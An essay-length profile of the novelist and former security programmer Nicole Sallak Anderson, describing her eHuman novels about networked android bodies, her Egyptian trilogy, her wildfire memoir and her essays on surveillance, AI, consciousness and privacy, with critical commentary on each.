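# Nicole Sallak Anderson: from computer science to novels and essays on technology

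## Her career as she describes it: computing, writing and present work

Nicole Sallak Anderson is an American novelist, essayist and blogger who studied computer science and worked on encryption and network security software before she published any fiction. Her first novel, *eHuman Dawn* (2013), is set in a future where people have given up their biological bodies for manufactured ones that must recharge on a network. Anyone who builds security software has to ask who runs a network, who can read the data sent over it and what happens to a user who loses access. Anderson asks the same questions about living forever as a machine, and they account for most of the interest of her fiction and essays on technology.

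Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. In Michigan Public's *'To Be A Machine' Digs Into The Meaning Of Humanity* (2017), the writer Mark O'Connell, who is not a transhumanist, describes it as "a rebellion against human existence as it has been given." The singularity is a supposed future point after which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. Mind transfer is moving a person's mind or identity from a biological body into an artificial one. The idea is common in fiction about transhumanists. Kirkus Reviews, for instance, describes a 2023 novel by Chris T. Armstrong about the dream of moving consciousness into robot bodies or computer memory.

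Anderson uses the word "singularity" loosely. In *Santa Cruz News Features Nicole Sallak-Anderson's eHuman Dawn*, a local news profile of 5 December 2013, she places her novel in a post-singularity world, by which she seems to mean one where people have merged with their machines. Her use of the term has little to do with runaway artificial intelligence.

### Degree and software work

Most of the public information about her software career comes from the short third-person biographies that writers supply to publishers and interviewers, so it is in effect her own account. The most exact one about her education is *Nicole Sallak Anderson*, a profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology. It must date from about 2014, because she was then editing a sequel that she hoped to release in early 2015. According to the profile, she earned a Bachelor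 of Science in computer science at Purdue University in 1994 and then developed encryption and network security software.

Encryption software scrambles data with a key, essentially a long secret number, so that an eavesdropper without the key cannot read it. Network security software protects connections by checking that a person or machine asking to connect is the one it claims to be, filtering traffic and looking for signs of intrusion. A programmer in either field assumes that someone hostile is listening, and learns that whoever holds the keys has great power over everyone else on the system.

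Later notes list a job that the 2014 ones leave out, chief technology officer (the executive in charge of a company's technical work) at a small Silicon Valley startup. The job appears in an undated note at the bookseller Abbey's and in her 2023 guest biography for The Tiny House, a podcast about living in very small homes. Neither note gives the company's name, its product or the years she worked there, and the earlier notes don't identify the employer for whom she wrote security software. The phrase "former CTO for a small Silicon Valley startup, turned novelist" suggests that she held the post before she wrote fiction, but a blurb is weak evidence for the order of events.

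Her computing career presumably began in or after 1994. By December 2013, the Santa Cruz News profile described it in the past tense, saying only that it had lasted "for years". The local journalist Julie Horner reports in *Wildfire* that Anderson left the Chicago suburbs to follow jobs in California, but does not say which jobs. Anderson says she moved to the Santa Cruz Mountains, within reach of Silicon Valley, in 2007. Neither connects the move with the startup.

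### The return to writing

In an interview of 10 June 2014, *Nicole Sallak Anderson, author of eHuman Dawn* (2014), she says that she wrote as a child and always wanted to be a writer, but that when she applied to college her father refused to pay for a degree in journalism or the arts. He wanted her to study something that would lead to a job. She chose software engineering, and describes coding as her "other love". She then stopped writing for years and took it up again around 2004 to manage stress.

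Nearly a decade passed between her return to writing and her first published book, *eHuman Dawn*. She calls it "the one novel that finally got the attention of an agent", which suggests that she had written other manuscripts before it. The idea came from a dream she had in 2010 or 2011, depending on which interview one counts back from. In the dream she lived in an android body that had to recharge on the network, and the government was shutting down the electrical grid to flush out terrorists. The first draft took three months and the editing another two years. During that time she went to a writing conference in San Rafael to learn how to pitch to agents, and she found a writing coach and an editor.

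According to the author note printed with the 2014 interview, her security work "inspired both the storyline and the science" of the novel. In the interview itself, she more modestly credits the dream with the story and says engineering gave her the knowledge of "computers, networking, encryption and data processing" she needed to write it. Her version is easier to believe, but the two are similar because the dream was already about a network, in which bodies had to recharge on a grid and so in effect belonged to whoever ran it. In the same interview answer, she concedes that her father was right about the degree.

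She started a blog the year the novel came out and named it after the book. Its early posts show her background in security programming more plainly than any of her author notes do. *Somebody's Watching Me*, from autumn 2013, discusses the public anger over Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Anderson finds it odd that people who post their family photographs online are so upset at being watched. She argues that companies spent billions on the internet and recover the money by collecting and analysing data on what users do, and that someone with a free email account is a "data set", not a customer. People still have a buffer, she says, because they choose what to put online and can invent a personality there. She worries that a device inside the body would remove this buffer, and that a person whose thoughts ran over a company's network could no longer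 be certain which of those thoughts were their own.

She carries the argument further in *Google Takes On Death*, a post about Calico, the company that Google set up in 2013 to study ageing. Suppose Calico sold an implant that kept people young and sent their medical data back to the company. Someone who distrusts Gmail can switch to Hushmail, an encrypted email service, but someone who distrusted Calico could leave only by having the implant removed, and would then grow old and die. The post's biology is shaky, since she writes as though a single gene caused ageing and a good search algorithm might find it, but the point about lock-in would hold for any life-extending device that needs its maker's network to work.

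These posts also make it hard to call her a transhumanist, if that means someone who wants a transhuman future. In *In Defense of the Senses* she points readers to the 2045 Initiative, which she says plans to transfer a human personality into an avatar by 2030 and into a hologram-like form by 2045. She says she will keep arguing for research and for consumers' rights, but she means to stay in her own body until its natural end. Writing characters who had no racing heart or sweating palms had shown her how much she relied on such things. The 2014 note calls *eHuman Dawn* a "transhumanist novel", which fits the book's subject better than its author's hopes.

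### The wildfire essays

In August 2020 the CZU Lightning Complex, a group of wildfires in the Santa Cruz Mountains, destroyed her home and everything she owned except what she had packed the night she evacuated. In *Rebuilding from a Wildfire*, a Tiny House podcast episode released on 26 May 2023, Waldman (2023) asked her how the loss had become a book. She answered that her blog had dealt mostly with technology, consciousness and sustainable living until the fire. Afterwards, she said, "writing and blogging about it really helped me heal", and she had followers who wanted to know how she was.

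The first essay told them what had happened. She then decided to write at least once a week and did so for a year, sometimes writing daily. She did not post all of the essays online. At the end of the year she saw in them what she calls "a story about a girl and her land", and she chose the essays that told it. She stresses that she wrote them as events unfolded. *Wildfire: Losing Everything, Gaining the World* is therefore closer to an edited diary than to a typical memoir, whose author already knows how things turned out.

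Anderson's account of *Wildfire* differs from other sources on small points. She says the book ends with her first night in the first of the tiny houses, which arrived in October 2021, but according to the Goodreads description it ends on the first anniversary of the fire. In the podcast, which she must have recorded in the spring, she says the book will be published on 1 May 2023, a date she chose because it is Beltane, a festival of the earth's renewal. Goodreads lists a 230-page hardcover published on 14 April. She mentions only a Kindle edition and a paperback, so the two dates may belong to different editions. The text was ready some months earlier, since BookLife (2023), a service for self-publishing authors, dates the book's submission for assessment to 8 January.

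According to that assessment, most of the characters in the essays are not human. They include several trees and a fairy who lives on the property and gives Anderson hints about how to live. Horner also found more worldly passages on insurance companies, the Californian housing crisis and the failures of people in charge. Anderson's move from encryption to these subjects was less sudden than the dates suggest. In a 2013 blog post called *The Web of Life*, she was already comparing the internet to an ecosystem and arguing that people who damage the land feel it in their own bodies. Her reason for writing had hardly changed either. She wrote to manage stress around 2004, described a morning journal in 2014 that got "the junk out of my head", and told Horner that writing the fire essays "was my way of healing".

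### Present work and changing self-description

The author notes, in rough order, show how she has presented herself over the years. The 2014 note describes her as the author of a transhumanist novel who "blogs and speaks on singularity, transhumanism, internet privacy, data manipulation and human consciousness". The undated note at Abbey's omits the first four subjects and calls her a novelist and blogger "focusing on the intersection of technology and consciousness". Bookswagon's *Nicole Sallak Anderson* prints the same text above a listing, dated 1 October 2021, for *Civilization's End*, one of her historical novels, so the wording was probably still in use around then. In the note for the 2023 podcast, that phrase is gone too, and her essays "range from AI and Zen to tiny house living to direct democracy" and the loneliness of modern parenting. The note lists a trilogy set in ancient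 Egypt, a contemporary romance and the memoir. It doesn't mention *eHuman Dawn* or transhumanism.

Her account of her technical past changes across the same notes. The later notes drop encryption and network security, which were a major selling point for the first novel, and mention her post as chief technology officer instead. Some of this is surely salesmanship, since an author note promotes the current book and a guest on a programme about tiny houses has little reason to bring up androids. The notes are good evidence of how she wanted readers to see her at a given time, but much weaker evidence that she had changed her mind about anything.

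Her BookLife profile, *Nicole Sallak Anderson*, is probably the most recent of these self-descriptions, though it is undated and may not reflect what she is doing now. It places her in Chicago and Santa Cruz, calls her a novelist, speaker and blogger, and credits her with five books. The Egyptian trilogy, the romance and the memoir already make five, so the count appears to omit *eHuman Dawn*. For current writing, it refers readers to her website and to "A Bedroom with the Bees", her Substack newsletter about the fire and life in a tiny home. She was still giving talks about the memoir a year or so after it appeared. Horner announces one in the mountain town of Boulder Creek, hosted by the local chamber of commerce, for Wednesday 17 April, a weekday and date that match 2024.

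The profile names no book in progress. Another undated entry, BookLife's *eHumanity*, suggests that she has gone back to her first subject. It describes a novel, *eHumanity: Bootstrap*, that retells the story of *eHuman Dawn* with a different lead character.

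## Her novels: the eHuman stories and the fiction that followed

*eHuman Dawn*, the novel that *Bootstrap* retells, first went on sale as an e-book on 27 November 2013. Story Merchant Books released a $14.95 edition on 26 March 2014, so some listings date the novel to 2014. Anderson told the Santa Cruz News that she liked the immediacy of an e-book, and she already had a trilogy in mind.

### How the world of *eHuman Dawn* works

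The story takes place in 2242, nearly two hundred years after the Great Shift, the novel's name for humanity's move into manufactured bodies. According to Timea Barabas's review, *Bestseller's World Reviews Nicole Sallak Anderson's eHuman Dawn*, disease, famine and overpopulation were endangering the world when scientists discovered how to store a person's "life essence" in an artificial body that does not age. A person living in such a body is an eHuman. In her blog post *In Defense of the Senses*, Anderson compares an eHuman to the android Data from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, if a human consciousness were operating him. eHumans can run for days without rest, and they never eat or drink. They also cannot reproduce, so nobody is born, and nobody dies as long as the power stays on.

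In *Sex in the eHuman City*, Anderson considers a milder technology than the eHuman body, an implant that people get at thirty to stop ageing while keeping their ordinary bodies. If nobody dies and couples go on having children, the population never stops growing, and someone has to decide who may have a child. The eHuman body avoids this problem because eHumans do not give birth. A marriage vow that lasts until death also makes no sense for them, and people in the novel live with "companions" for a few decades at a time.

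She explains humanity's acceptance of all this in more commercial than scientific terms. In *Which Side Are You On?*, she writes that big business leads the Great Shift because there is a great deal of money in it, and that government goes along because a networked population is easy to control. Another post describes the new body as a gift of health for everyone on Earth, "whether you want it or not". The plot has a similar hierarchy. Harriet Klausner (2014) writes in her review, *eHuman Dawn*, that the World Leader, Rosario Donahi, has a boss, "King" Edgar Prince, and the backing of an organisation called Guardian Enterprises.

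The rulers govern through Neuro, the thought-controlled network operating system to which every eHuman is connected. In *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?* (2014), Anderson calls Neuro the novel's artificial intelligence and describes eHumans as a blend of AI and their own consciousness. Because software from the network helps eHumans think, the World Government can watch them continuously and influence their thoughts and memories. Most don't know that they live under a dictatorship. The government also controls the electrical grid that recharges their bodies, so it can kill a city by cutting the power. Early in the novel, it has unplugged Chengdu and New Chelyabinsk in a campaign against an underground Resistance. The next cities on its list include New Omaha, home of the journalist Adam Winter.

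Anderson's years in network security show in the novel. The whole species depends on one network and one grid, and each is what engineers call a single point of failure, a component whose loss brings down everything else. Anderson also shows a good grasp of how intruders work. Alrisha, the Resistance's lead "hacktivist" (a hacker with a political cause), tells another character that someone has probably downloaded a small app to that character's processor to erase the last few days of memory. She adds that eHuman software "is really very easy to manipulate". A computer that accepts software over a network depends on the sender being trustworthy, and an eHuman has no way to refuse what is sent.

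Anderson's first assignment as a lead engineer may have influenced her fiction. In the second part of *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?*, she recalls managing repairs to software that customers were already using, and learning more in a few months than in four years of college. The colleagues she most admired knew what would happen to the whole system if one part failed.

The Resistance, led by Dawn, the first eHuman ever created, wants to gain control of Neuro and use it to bring down the World Government. The plan has an obvious weakness, because if it worked, Neuro would still have all its old powers, with the Resistance in control of them.

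### Adam Winter's argument about memory

An unhappy eHuman can "Jump" into a new body and start a new life, but loses all memory of the old one. Adam is one of the few who have never Jumped. According to Barabas, Adam sees Jumping as equivalent to death and argues that true immortality lies in memory.

The book opens with Adam's loss of Miranda Valentine, his companion for almost fifty years, who has Jumped. A healthy eHuman now exists somewhere in a new body, who has never heard of Adam and remembers none of those years. Miranda's life essence may have moved across, as the official theory holds, but it carried nothing by which Adam or Miranda herself could recognise her. Adam reasons that if nothing that made up her life has survived, "starting afresh" is a euphemism for dying while someone else begins. A person who wants to live forever must therefore keep remembering, so he stays in his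 old body. The philosopher John Locke held a similar view in the seventeenth century, arguing that a person reaches back in time only as far as their consciousness of the past does.

Most people in the novel evidently disagree with Adam. After two centuries, someone might reasonably prefer to forget their quarrels and bereavements. Their society also depends on the belief that a person can survive a change of body. Adam can accept this, because a transfer that preserves memory passes his test. He could add that forgetting helps the government. Barabas describes a constant struggle to keep the population "ignorant and happy", and people who have forgotten the last fifty years can't compare them with the present. That is a good reason to distrust the Jump, but it doesn't show that Jumping is death.

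Adam's own past is a much bigger problem for him. He does not know who he was before the Great Shift, and the plot depends on his finding out. Dawn and Origen, another member of the Resistance, tell him who he is, and in the publisher's blurb he claims an "inheritance". But by his own test, the man who lived before the Shift should count as dead, and Adam as somebody else. If Adam still has that man's bonds and duties, identity can survive forgetting, and Miranda may be alive after all.

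His one way out is that memory may be hidden without being destroyed, much as a deleted file often stays on a disk until something overwrites it. Adam would then be the same man, cut off from part of his mind, and a Jump would be death only if it erased the record completely. So it matters a good deal whether Adam recovers his memories of his earlier life or only hears about it from Dawn, and neither Barabas nor Klausner makes this clear.

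Alrisha's app poses a different problem. If a person is their memories, anyone who can edit those memories can kill that person a few days at a time, without moving them to a new body, so refusing to Jump protects Adam much less than he thinks. Anderson seems to have had this in mind, because in *Sex in the eHuman City* she asks whether her feelings would matter if someone could program her to forget them.

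Anderson is less sure than Adam that an eHuman with an intact memory is still a human being. In *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?* she quotes the computer scientist David Gelernter, who attacks the futurist Ray Kurzweil for assuming that an immortal man built mainly of semiconductors would still be a man. She admits that the same thought crossed her mind "over and over again" as she wrote. She wants Adam and Dawn to be human, but it bothers her that the scientists who created them completely control their needs and desires. For her, being human depends on having wishes of one's own, which an eHuman could lack even with two hundred years of perfect memory.

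### Two reviews and a publisher's blog

Barabas's review praises the book without reservation and recommends it to anyone who likes dystopias. Barabas places it in the tradition of George Orwell's *1984* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and credits Anderson's computing background for the detail of the setting. Barabas also distinguishes three stories in the novel, one about individuals, a political one about the Resistance, and one about the species, in which humanity is about to enter a further stage of evolution.

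Klausner was nearly as warm, calling the novel an allegorical "morality tale" driven by its characters, with a nod to Zager and Evans's song "In the Year 2525". The review's one complaint is that the action starts slowly and the mass murders happen "off page". The complaint is fair, since Anderson opens with a break-up and the villains kill by switching off the electricity in distant cities, which is frightening as an idea but doesn't make much of a scene.

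The Barabas review survives in a repost on the blog of Ken Atchity, who was not neutral. He founded Story Merchant Books, according to the BookLife page for his book *Tell Your Story to the World & Sell it for Millions*, and was still its chief executive when he announced *Write Your Own Obituary Coaching* (2023). He also reposted the Santa Cruz News profile. Nothing suggests that he influenced what Barabas wrote, but a publisher chooses which reviews to repost and would be unlikely to repost an unfavourable one.

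Story Merchant Books' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an "incubator" that issues e-books and print-on-demand editions. Authors paid an initial fee as an advance against the company's ten per cent commission on their earnings. In the June 2014 interview, Anderson says that she had full control over the content and still had help from an editor and staff, which she preferred to publishing entirely alone or with a traditional house. Her agent, whom she doesn't name, had earlier submitted the manuscript to publishers with a specially designed cover that showed Dawn's eye. The agent may have been Atchity's company, which also represented a few books to traditional publishers.

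### The sequel and the rewritten trilogy

Anderson had written most of the sequel, *eHuman Deception*, by December 2013 and had a complete first draft by the following June. The book was out by late November 2015, when she offered both novels free on Kindle for five days in her Thanksgiving post, *Gratitude—The Secret of Success*. She was also selling both in paperback. That same year, the Lifeboat Foundation included her short story *The Birth of the Dawn* in *Visions of the Future*, a 682-page anthology. Judging by its title, the story tells how the first eHuman came into being.

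The third novel seems to have appeared nearly a decade later. In the meantime, the first two dropped out of Anderson's author notes. Her Audible note lists neither, despite the statement that "all of her books" are available, so she may have withdrawn the old novels while she rewrote them. A new series, the eHuman Trilogy, followed, consisting of *Bootstrap* (copyright 2023, audiobook January 2024), *Quantium* (May 2024) and *Reboot* (September 2024).

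The evidence that *Bootstrap* reworks the first novel is its BookLife blurb, which repeats most of the 2013 blurb word for word, including the paradise on earth and the two hundred years in a body of metal, fibre optics and plastic, though Dawn is now the one who has lived those years. It is unclear how much of the old text survives, because the change of protagonist alters the story. Adam was a citizen whom the government had deceived, whereas Dawn helped to found the new order and discovers that it is "a cage for all of humanity".

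The forgotten past has also moved from Adam to Dawn. She must find Elijah Prince, the creator and former lover she has forgotten, and download a secret code that he carries into Neuro before the government cuts the power. Adam had a lost identity, an inheritance and an old bond with Dawn, so he may well be Elijah under another name, and some relation of Edgar Prince, but this is a guess from two blurbs and a review. *Quantium* presumably does for *eHuman Deception* what *Bootstrap* does for the first book, but the only evidence is its place in the series.

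"Jump" had two senses from the start, and its meaning did not change between the two versions. In the 2013 blurb's question of whether readers are ready to Jump as the Great Shift approaches, the word means entering an eHuman body for the first time. In the novel's opening lines, it means Miranda's move from one eHuman body to another. The description of Anderson's *Reboot* (2024) has only the first sense, in the phrase "not everyone Jumped".

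In the first novel, all of humanity appeared to have moved into machine bodies. The last novel has a stronghold called Dynamica, where the Peoples of the AMMA, who refused the Great Shift, still live in the flesh and guard an old secret. A Collaborative Government now runs eHumanity, so the World Government must have fallen somewhere in the first two books. Dawn, Adam and Origen choose to become flesh again and go to live in Dynamica. The new government wants to bring Dynamica's people "into the fold", and they want to live openly and in safety. Edgar Prince stirs up hatred on both sides.

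If the blurbs are accurate, the trilogy begins with escape from a system of control and ends with two kinds of people trying to share a world built on freedom of choice. The return to biological bodies makes that freedom real. An eHuman in 2242 could not leave Neuro and live, which is a harsher form of the lock-in in Anderson's Calico post. Once people can return to a biological body, they can leave if they distrust whoever runs the network, though presumably they will then grow old and die. Being able to leave also addresses the weakness in the Resistance's plan better than a kinder administrator would.

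Coexistence still looks unequal. Only the machine people need the grid, but they have the larger state, and "into the fold" could mean partnership or absorption. Anderson appears to settle the conflict through Edgar's memory. His former wife, Atienne, has to remind him of his past so that he can let go of his need to control the future. Forgetting, which Adam believed was a kind of death, seems to have helped make Edgar a tyrant.

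### Ancient Egypt and a romance

Between the two versions of the eHuman story, Anderson published a historical trilogy, *Song of the King's Heart*. She says it grew out of research on rebellions for another novel. The trilogy is about the Great Egyptian Revolt against the Ptolemies, the Greek-speaking Macedonian dynasty that ruled Egypt after Alexander the Great. The rebels held much of the south for about twenty years until the Ptolemies defeated them in 186 BCE. The hero, Prince Ankhmakis, wants to win back the throne for a native king. The heroine, Natasa, is training to be High Priestess of Isis when *Origins* begins, in 205 BCE, and worshippers of the god Set threaten the bond between them.

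J. Lynn Else, reviewing *Origins* for the Historical Novel Society, liked the historical notes that introduce each chapter, the early characterisation and, most of all, a visit to an archaeological site where the ancient characters explore a past that is ancient even to them. Else thought the second half was much weaker, "mostly 'sex magic'" with some political plotting between the erotic scenes. Else also objected that the women in the book are princesses who produce heirs, sex priestesses, or healers sworn to Hathor who must stay celibate on pain of death. The celibacy rule is odd, because Hathor was a goddess of music, dance and drunkenness whose sexual side was prominent in Egyptian literature.

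Else's other example is a character who keeps a crystal skull to remind himself that his intellect is his most prized possession. Egyptians located thought in the heart, and the famous crystal skulls date from the nineteenth century. Else found evidence of research but thought much of it fell outside the period.

In *Blood and Chaos*, Ankhmakis is away at war, and Natasa, now a powerful healer, has enemies at court, including his jealous queen and scheming brother. Mada (2021) gave the book ten out of ten on the fantasy site FanFiAddict and compared it with Wilbur Smith's historical novels. Mada was moved by the idea that Egypt fell more through infighting than military weakness, and praised how the book brings its religion to life. The reviewer warns new readers to start with *Origins* because the second book makes no sense without it.

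Else's review is more useful than Mada's. Mada wrote for a promotional blog tour after Anderson got in touch, and gets some of the history wrong, dating the Battle of Raphia to 272 BCE instead of 217. But the reviewers read different volumes, and Anderson may have improved between them. The last book, *Civilization's End*, had no reviews on its Bookswagon page.

The remaining novel is the contemporary romance, *It Takes Two*. Anderson's note at Audible adds only that it has "a reincarnation twist".

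## Her essays and her connection with IEET

While writing the eHuman novels, Anderson also wrote essays on the real technologies behind them. Most appeared on her blog and some with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded in 2004. IEET calls its outlook technoprogressive, meaning it believes that technological progress can widen freedom and well-being in democratic societies if the technology is safe and people share its benefits fairly. In the novels, Anderson worries about technology whose owners share nothing, so her interests overlapped with the institute's.

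### Her standing at IEET

The evidence shows only that Anderson was an IEET contributor. IEET appoints fellows and affiliate scholars, but contributors need not hold an appointment. In *Gratitude—The Secret of Success*, her Thanksgiving post of November 2015, she thanks readers who may know only her blog "or my work posted on IEET". She doesn't name the essays, say when they appeared, or claim a title at IEET.

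*Welcome to New Affiliate Scholar and Fellow* (Olson, 2012) reported that IEET had appointed Nikki Olson as an affiliate scholar and the philosopher David Pearce as a fellow. *New Affiliate Scholars* (Messerly, 2014) reported the appointments of John Messerly, also a philosopher, and the activist Amon Twyman. In 2015 IEET announced that "four of our writers" had accepted appointments as affiliate scholars. They were already writing for the institute, so publishing there did not by itself confer the title.

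Nothing confirms that Anderson was ever a fellow or an affiliate scholar. Her name does not appear in any of the three notices, on IEET's *Senior Fellows* page (which also lists ordinary fellows), or on its *Affiliates* page. The current pages are weak evidence about the past, because only one of the seven affiliate scholars in those notices, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, is still on the affiliates page. Her own author notes are stronger evidence, because none mentions an IEET title, even though one would have helped to sell a transhumanist novel. She may have held an appointment that left no record, but the available evidence supports only the description "IEET contributor."

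The Lifeboat Foundation lists her biography under the heading "Advisory Board". The biography covers the topics of her blog and talks, from the singularity to data manipulation, but not what she advised on. The profile also lists fifteen of her articles, many of them posts from her blog.

Only the titles are available for six of the fifteen essays. *One Nation, Left Behind*, *I'm a Believer* and *Where My Demons Hide* reveal little about their subjects. *Dancing With Myself* is about whether humans can truly fall in love with an operating system, and *It's Not My Fault* is about "the reality of group evil". The sixth is a review of *The Transhumanist Wager*, a novel by the futurist Zoltan Istvan in which the transhumanist Jethro Knights seeks immortality through science while religious fanatics and struggling governments try to stop him. Anderson's BookLife profile also mentions essays on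 AI and Zen. These titles and descriptions give at most her subjects, not her opinions.

### The internet as common land

Anderson's main political claim about the internet is that it belongs to everyone's culture, regardless of who paid for the cables. She made it in *Which Side Are You On?*, written in December 2013 after leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency had spied on players of *World of Warcraft* and *Second Life*. That autumn she had found the public anger over surveillance odd, but now she was angry herself and wrote that spying on gamers came close to breaking and entering. She argued that people reveal more of themselves at play than in a bank statement. She had once driven a thirteen-year-old boy home in time for an online battle with friends from all over the world, and she thought the game was a real place to him.

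The same week, Microsoft, Google and six other technology firms called for laws to curb the agency, as did more than 500 authors. Anderson thought this was a good sign. In her view, business and government both want people's data, so artists have to enter the argument as a third party and defend the "cultural commons". She said the firms wanted to know everything about their customers and objected to state spying because it might hurt sales. The alliance can't do much for her, though, because firms that depend on personal data will support limits on the state but not on the commercial collection she had complained about a few months earlier.

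*Protecting the Cultural Commons*, a June 2016 blog post, is apparently a version of an essay already on the Lifeboat list. In it she asks President Obama to protect net neutrality as Roosevelt (presumably Theodore) had protected open land. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must carry all traffic on equal terms. She writes that letting businesses own the internet and use it only for commerce is "like logging a virgin forest". People can do it, she says, but they lose part of themselves.

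The comparison is imperfect because Roosevelt could protect land that the government already held, whereas private companies own most of the internet's cables and servers, as Anderson herself had stressed in 2013. Net neutrality also binds only the companies that carry the data, so it does not stop a free email service from treating its users as data sets. She was still right to ask for legislation, because the Federal Communications Commission had adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 without a new law, and under new leadership it voted to repeal them in 2017.

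Anderson trusts hackers more than companies or the state. In *The Web of Life* she compares internet whistleblowers to canaries in a coal mine, and argues that they protect the network much as the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, protects wilderness. In *Hacktivism* (November 2015) she applies the idea to war. Her father built communications towers for the US Army in Vietnam. Enemy soldiers shot at him on his way to work every morning and destroyed the tower every night. Anderson thinks being able to disrupt an enemy's communications from a keyboard is a great improvement. The hacker group Anonymous had just flooded pro-Islamic State hashtags with videos of the singer Rick Astley, and another group, GhostSec, had covered a website linked to the organisation's supporters with advertisements for Viagra and Prozac. She expects volunteers to keep doing this work because many good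 programmers don't want military duty, and because a career in computer forensics can mean working mostly on child abuse cases.

She offers no evidence that the pranks kept anyone from joining Islamic State. Her approval is also hard to reconcile with her anger at the NSA. GhostSec took over someone else's website without permission, and an anonymous group that attacks the wrong people is even harder to hold to account than a government agency. She seems to approve of the pranks mainly because they target Islamic State.

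### What a machine would need

*Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?*, a pair of posts from January 2014, is about the limits of AI at that time. Anderson borrows a test from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who asked whether an alligator could run the hundred-metre hurdles. Any adult can work out that it couldn't, but Google returned pages about the Florida Gators athletics team. Her own example is an implant that monitors the blood and gets stuck the first time its owner eats a curry, because curry wasn't in the requirements.

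She argues that software is only as good as the people who write it, so a computer can have common sense if its makers do. She says the same of values. She thinks a scientific culture that clears rain forests to raise cattle for fast food will build AI that is just as careless of life, since AI "can only become what we are". She proposes hiring engineers who understand how people live as well as how code works.

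As a rule about ability, this was already wrong in 2014. Chess programs had for decades been beating the people who wrote them, and a system that learns from examples can learn things that no engineer wrote down. Current chatbots handle the alligator example easily, and not because their makers hired wiser programmers. Her point about values has held up better, because systems trained on human writing do absorb human prejudices. But good intentions are not enough either, since the engineers who forgot about curry presumably meant no harm.

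Two posts from the same winter discuss what people should learn if machines can store the facts. In *It's The Question That Drives Us*, Anderson argues that schools should teach children to ask good questions, because a search engine can supply the date on which the Vandals sacked Rome. She admits that children need to know the rough order of events, which is a large concession because someone who knows nothing about Rome won't think to ask about the Vandals. In *Minding the Geek Gap*, she urges everyone over twelve to learn programming, partly because she wants humanists to help design the networked world. She also cites a forecast that the United States would have 1.4 million new software jobs by 2022, with enough computer science graduates to fill only 30 per cent of them, and promises readers, "You'll always have a job." By 2015 she was describing a future society in which no job lasts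 a lifetime, and AI systems that write code have since made her promise look even more rash.

Anderson made her fullest argument about machine minds in *Artificial Intelligence is Already Here*, from the autumn of 2015. She defined intelligence as the ability to take in information, store it and act on it, and consciousness as the ability to see oneself as "I am". By the first definition, AI already existed. To explain the second, she described how a small child learns to walk, then to talk, then to think. Walking comes from built-in reflexes and early speech from imitation. Her elder son at first said "We do it", then "Baby do it", then used his own name, and at about two and a half said "I do it". She considered this the moment he became conscious. She put most of the machines of 2015 at the walking stage and self-driving cars at the talking stage, because they imitated human drivers and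 learned from experience. She doubted that anyone could program the last stage, which she thought went beyond reflex and imitation.

Chatbots constantly say "I", but this alone doesn't show whether they have a self, because the word is as easy to imitate as any other. She also says that a programmed machine cannot refuse to act unless its hardware is broken, but developers now train chatbots to refuse some requests. Her definition is doubtful for children too. A baby who has never said "I" can surely be in pain, so her son probably had experiences before he was two and a half and only gained self-awareness then. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), many leading experts see a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term, while other prominent theorists think it is far off.

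The essay also raises a problem for the idea of eHumans. In *Practicing Discipline in Scientific Endeavor*, another 2015 post, she calls the conscious part of a person "the part we hope to download into computers someday", and says that she calls it the Lux in her novels. But if the sense of self lies outside the body's programs, as she argues in the other essay, copying those programs into a machine would leave it behind. Mind transfer would have to move something that isn't software, and she doesn't explain how.

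### Human worth after automation

In 2015 Anderson attended a conference in Oakland run by Brighter Brains, a group whose events she spoke at. An older man there told her that he saw no point in people once robots had taken their jobs. She answers him in *Hey Humans*. Machines were already better at standardised tests and assembly lines, she writes, so people have lost to them if speed or strength is the measure of human worth. She argues that people need care, touch, encouragement and company from one another, and that no robot will ever replace her friends or family.

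She may be right about her own friends, but other people might settle for a machine and give it the time they would have spent with a friend, even if it doesn't love them. In her review of the TV series *Humans*, written the same year, she describes a policeman who feels redundant because his injured wife prefers her robot carer, and a little girl who would rather have the household robot put her to bed. Outside fiction, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence vs Love* describes people who now spend hours telling AI systems about fears and secrets that they struggle to share with other people.

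The man in Oakland was also worried about money, which Anderson discusses in *The Social Fabric of a Technically Advanced Society*. Following the journalist Paul Mason, she argues that economics assumes scarcity, whereas anyone can copy information without limit. Kodak once needed more than 100,000 employees to deliver people's photographs, and Instagram needed fewer than twenty. She concludes that every country should separate income from work and guarantee its citizens housing, food, transport and health care. But copying makes only information abundant. Land, building materials and nurses' time remain as scarce as before, so someone would still need to pay for a basic income, and she doesn't say who.

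In the same essay she proposes replacing legislatures with direct democracy. Citizens would propose, discuss and vote on laws through a phone or an implant, while "servant leaders" kept the discussion civil. She admits that this would need "a great security system" and an educated public, but she mentions security only briefly, although she used to write network security software. An online ballot has to stay secret and still let voters check that the system counted it correctly. Malicious software on a phone could also change a vote before the phone encrypted it. The servant leaders would have considerable power too, since they could influence which proposals people took seriously.

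### Privacy in a network of minds

In *Mindfulness and Shamelessness*, a 2015 essay on privacy, Anderson writes that people will inevitably connect their minds to a network, whether by headset, implant or surgery. One group might own that network, as in *eHuman Dawn*, or everyone might share it, as she tried to imagine in *eHuman Deception*. She prefers the shared version, but argues that it can work only if people stop hiding things. In her view, people with secrets build systems of secrecy to protect them, and people with bad motives then use those systems to manipulate everyone else. She therefore recommends mindfulness, which she describes as watching one's own thoughts and motives without judging them, and shamelessness, which is refusing to be embarrassed by what one finds.

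She asks scientists for similar self-knowledge in the *Discipline* essay. She says Pythagoras's pupils combined mathematics with music, meditation and giving up their possessions, and she blames some of the harm done with technology on scientists who never learned to control their greed or anger. She may be right, but calm, decent people also cause plenty of harm by doing what their employers pay them to do.

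Shamelessness would certainly weaken a blackmailer, but it would be much less use against an employer, an insurer or a police force, because they don't need anyone to feel ashamed. A government can jail a dissident who is proud of every thought, and it will find the dissident sooner if it can read those thoughts. In 2013 Anderson valued the buffer between herself and the version of her that Google knew, and feared the implant that would remove it. Two years later she was asking people to give up that buffer voluntarily, before anyone had worked out how to keep the wrong people from controlling the network.
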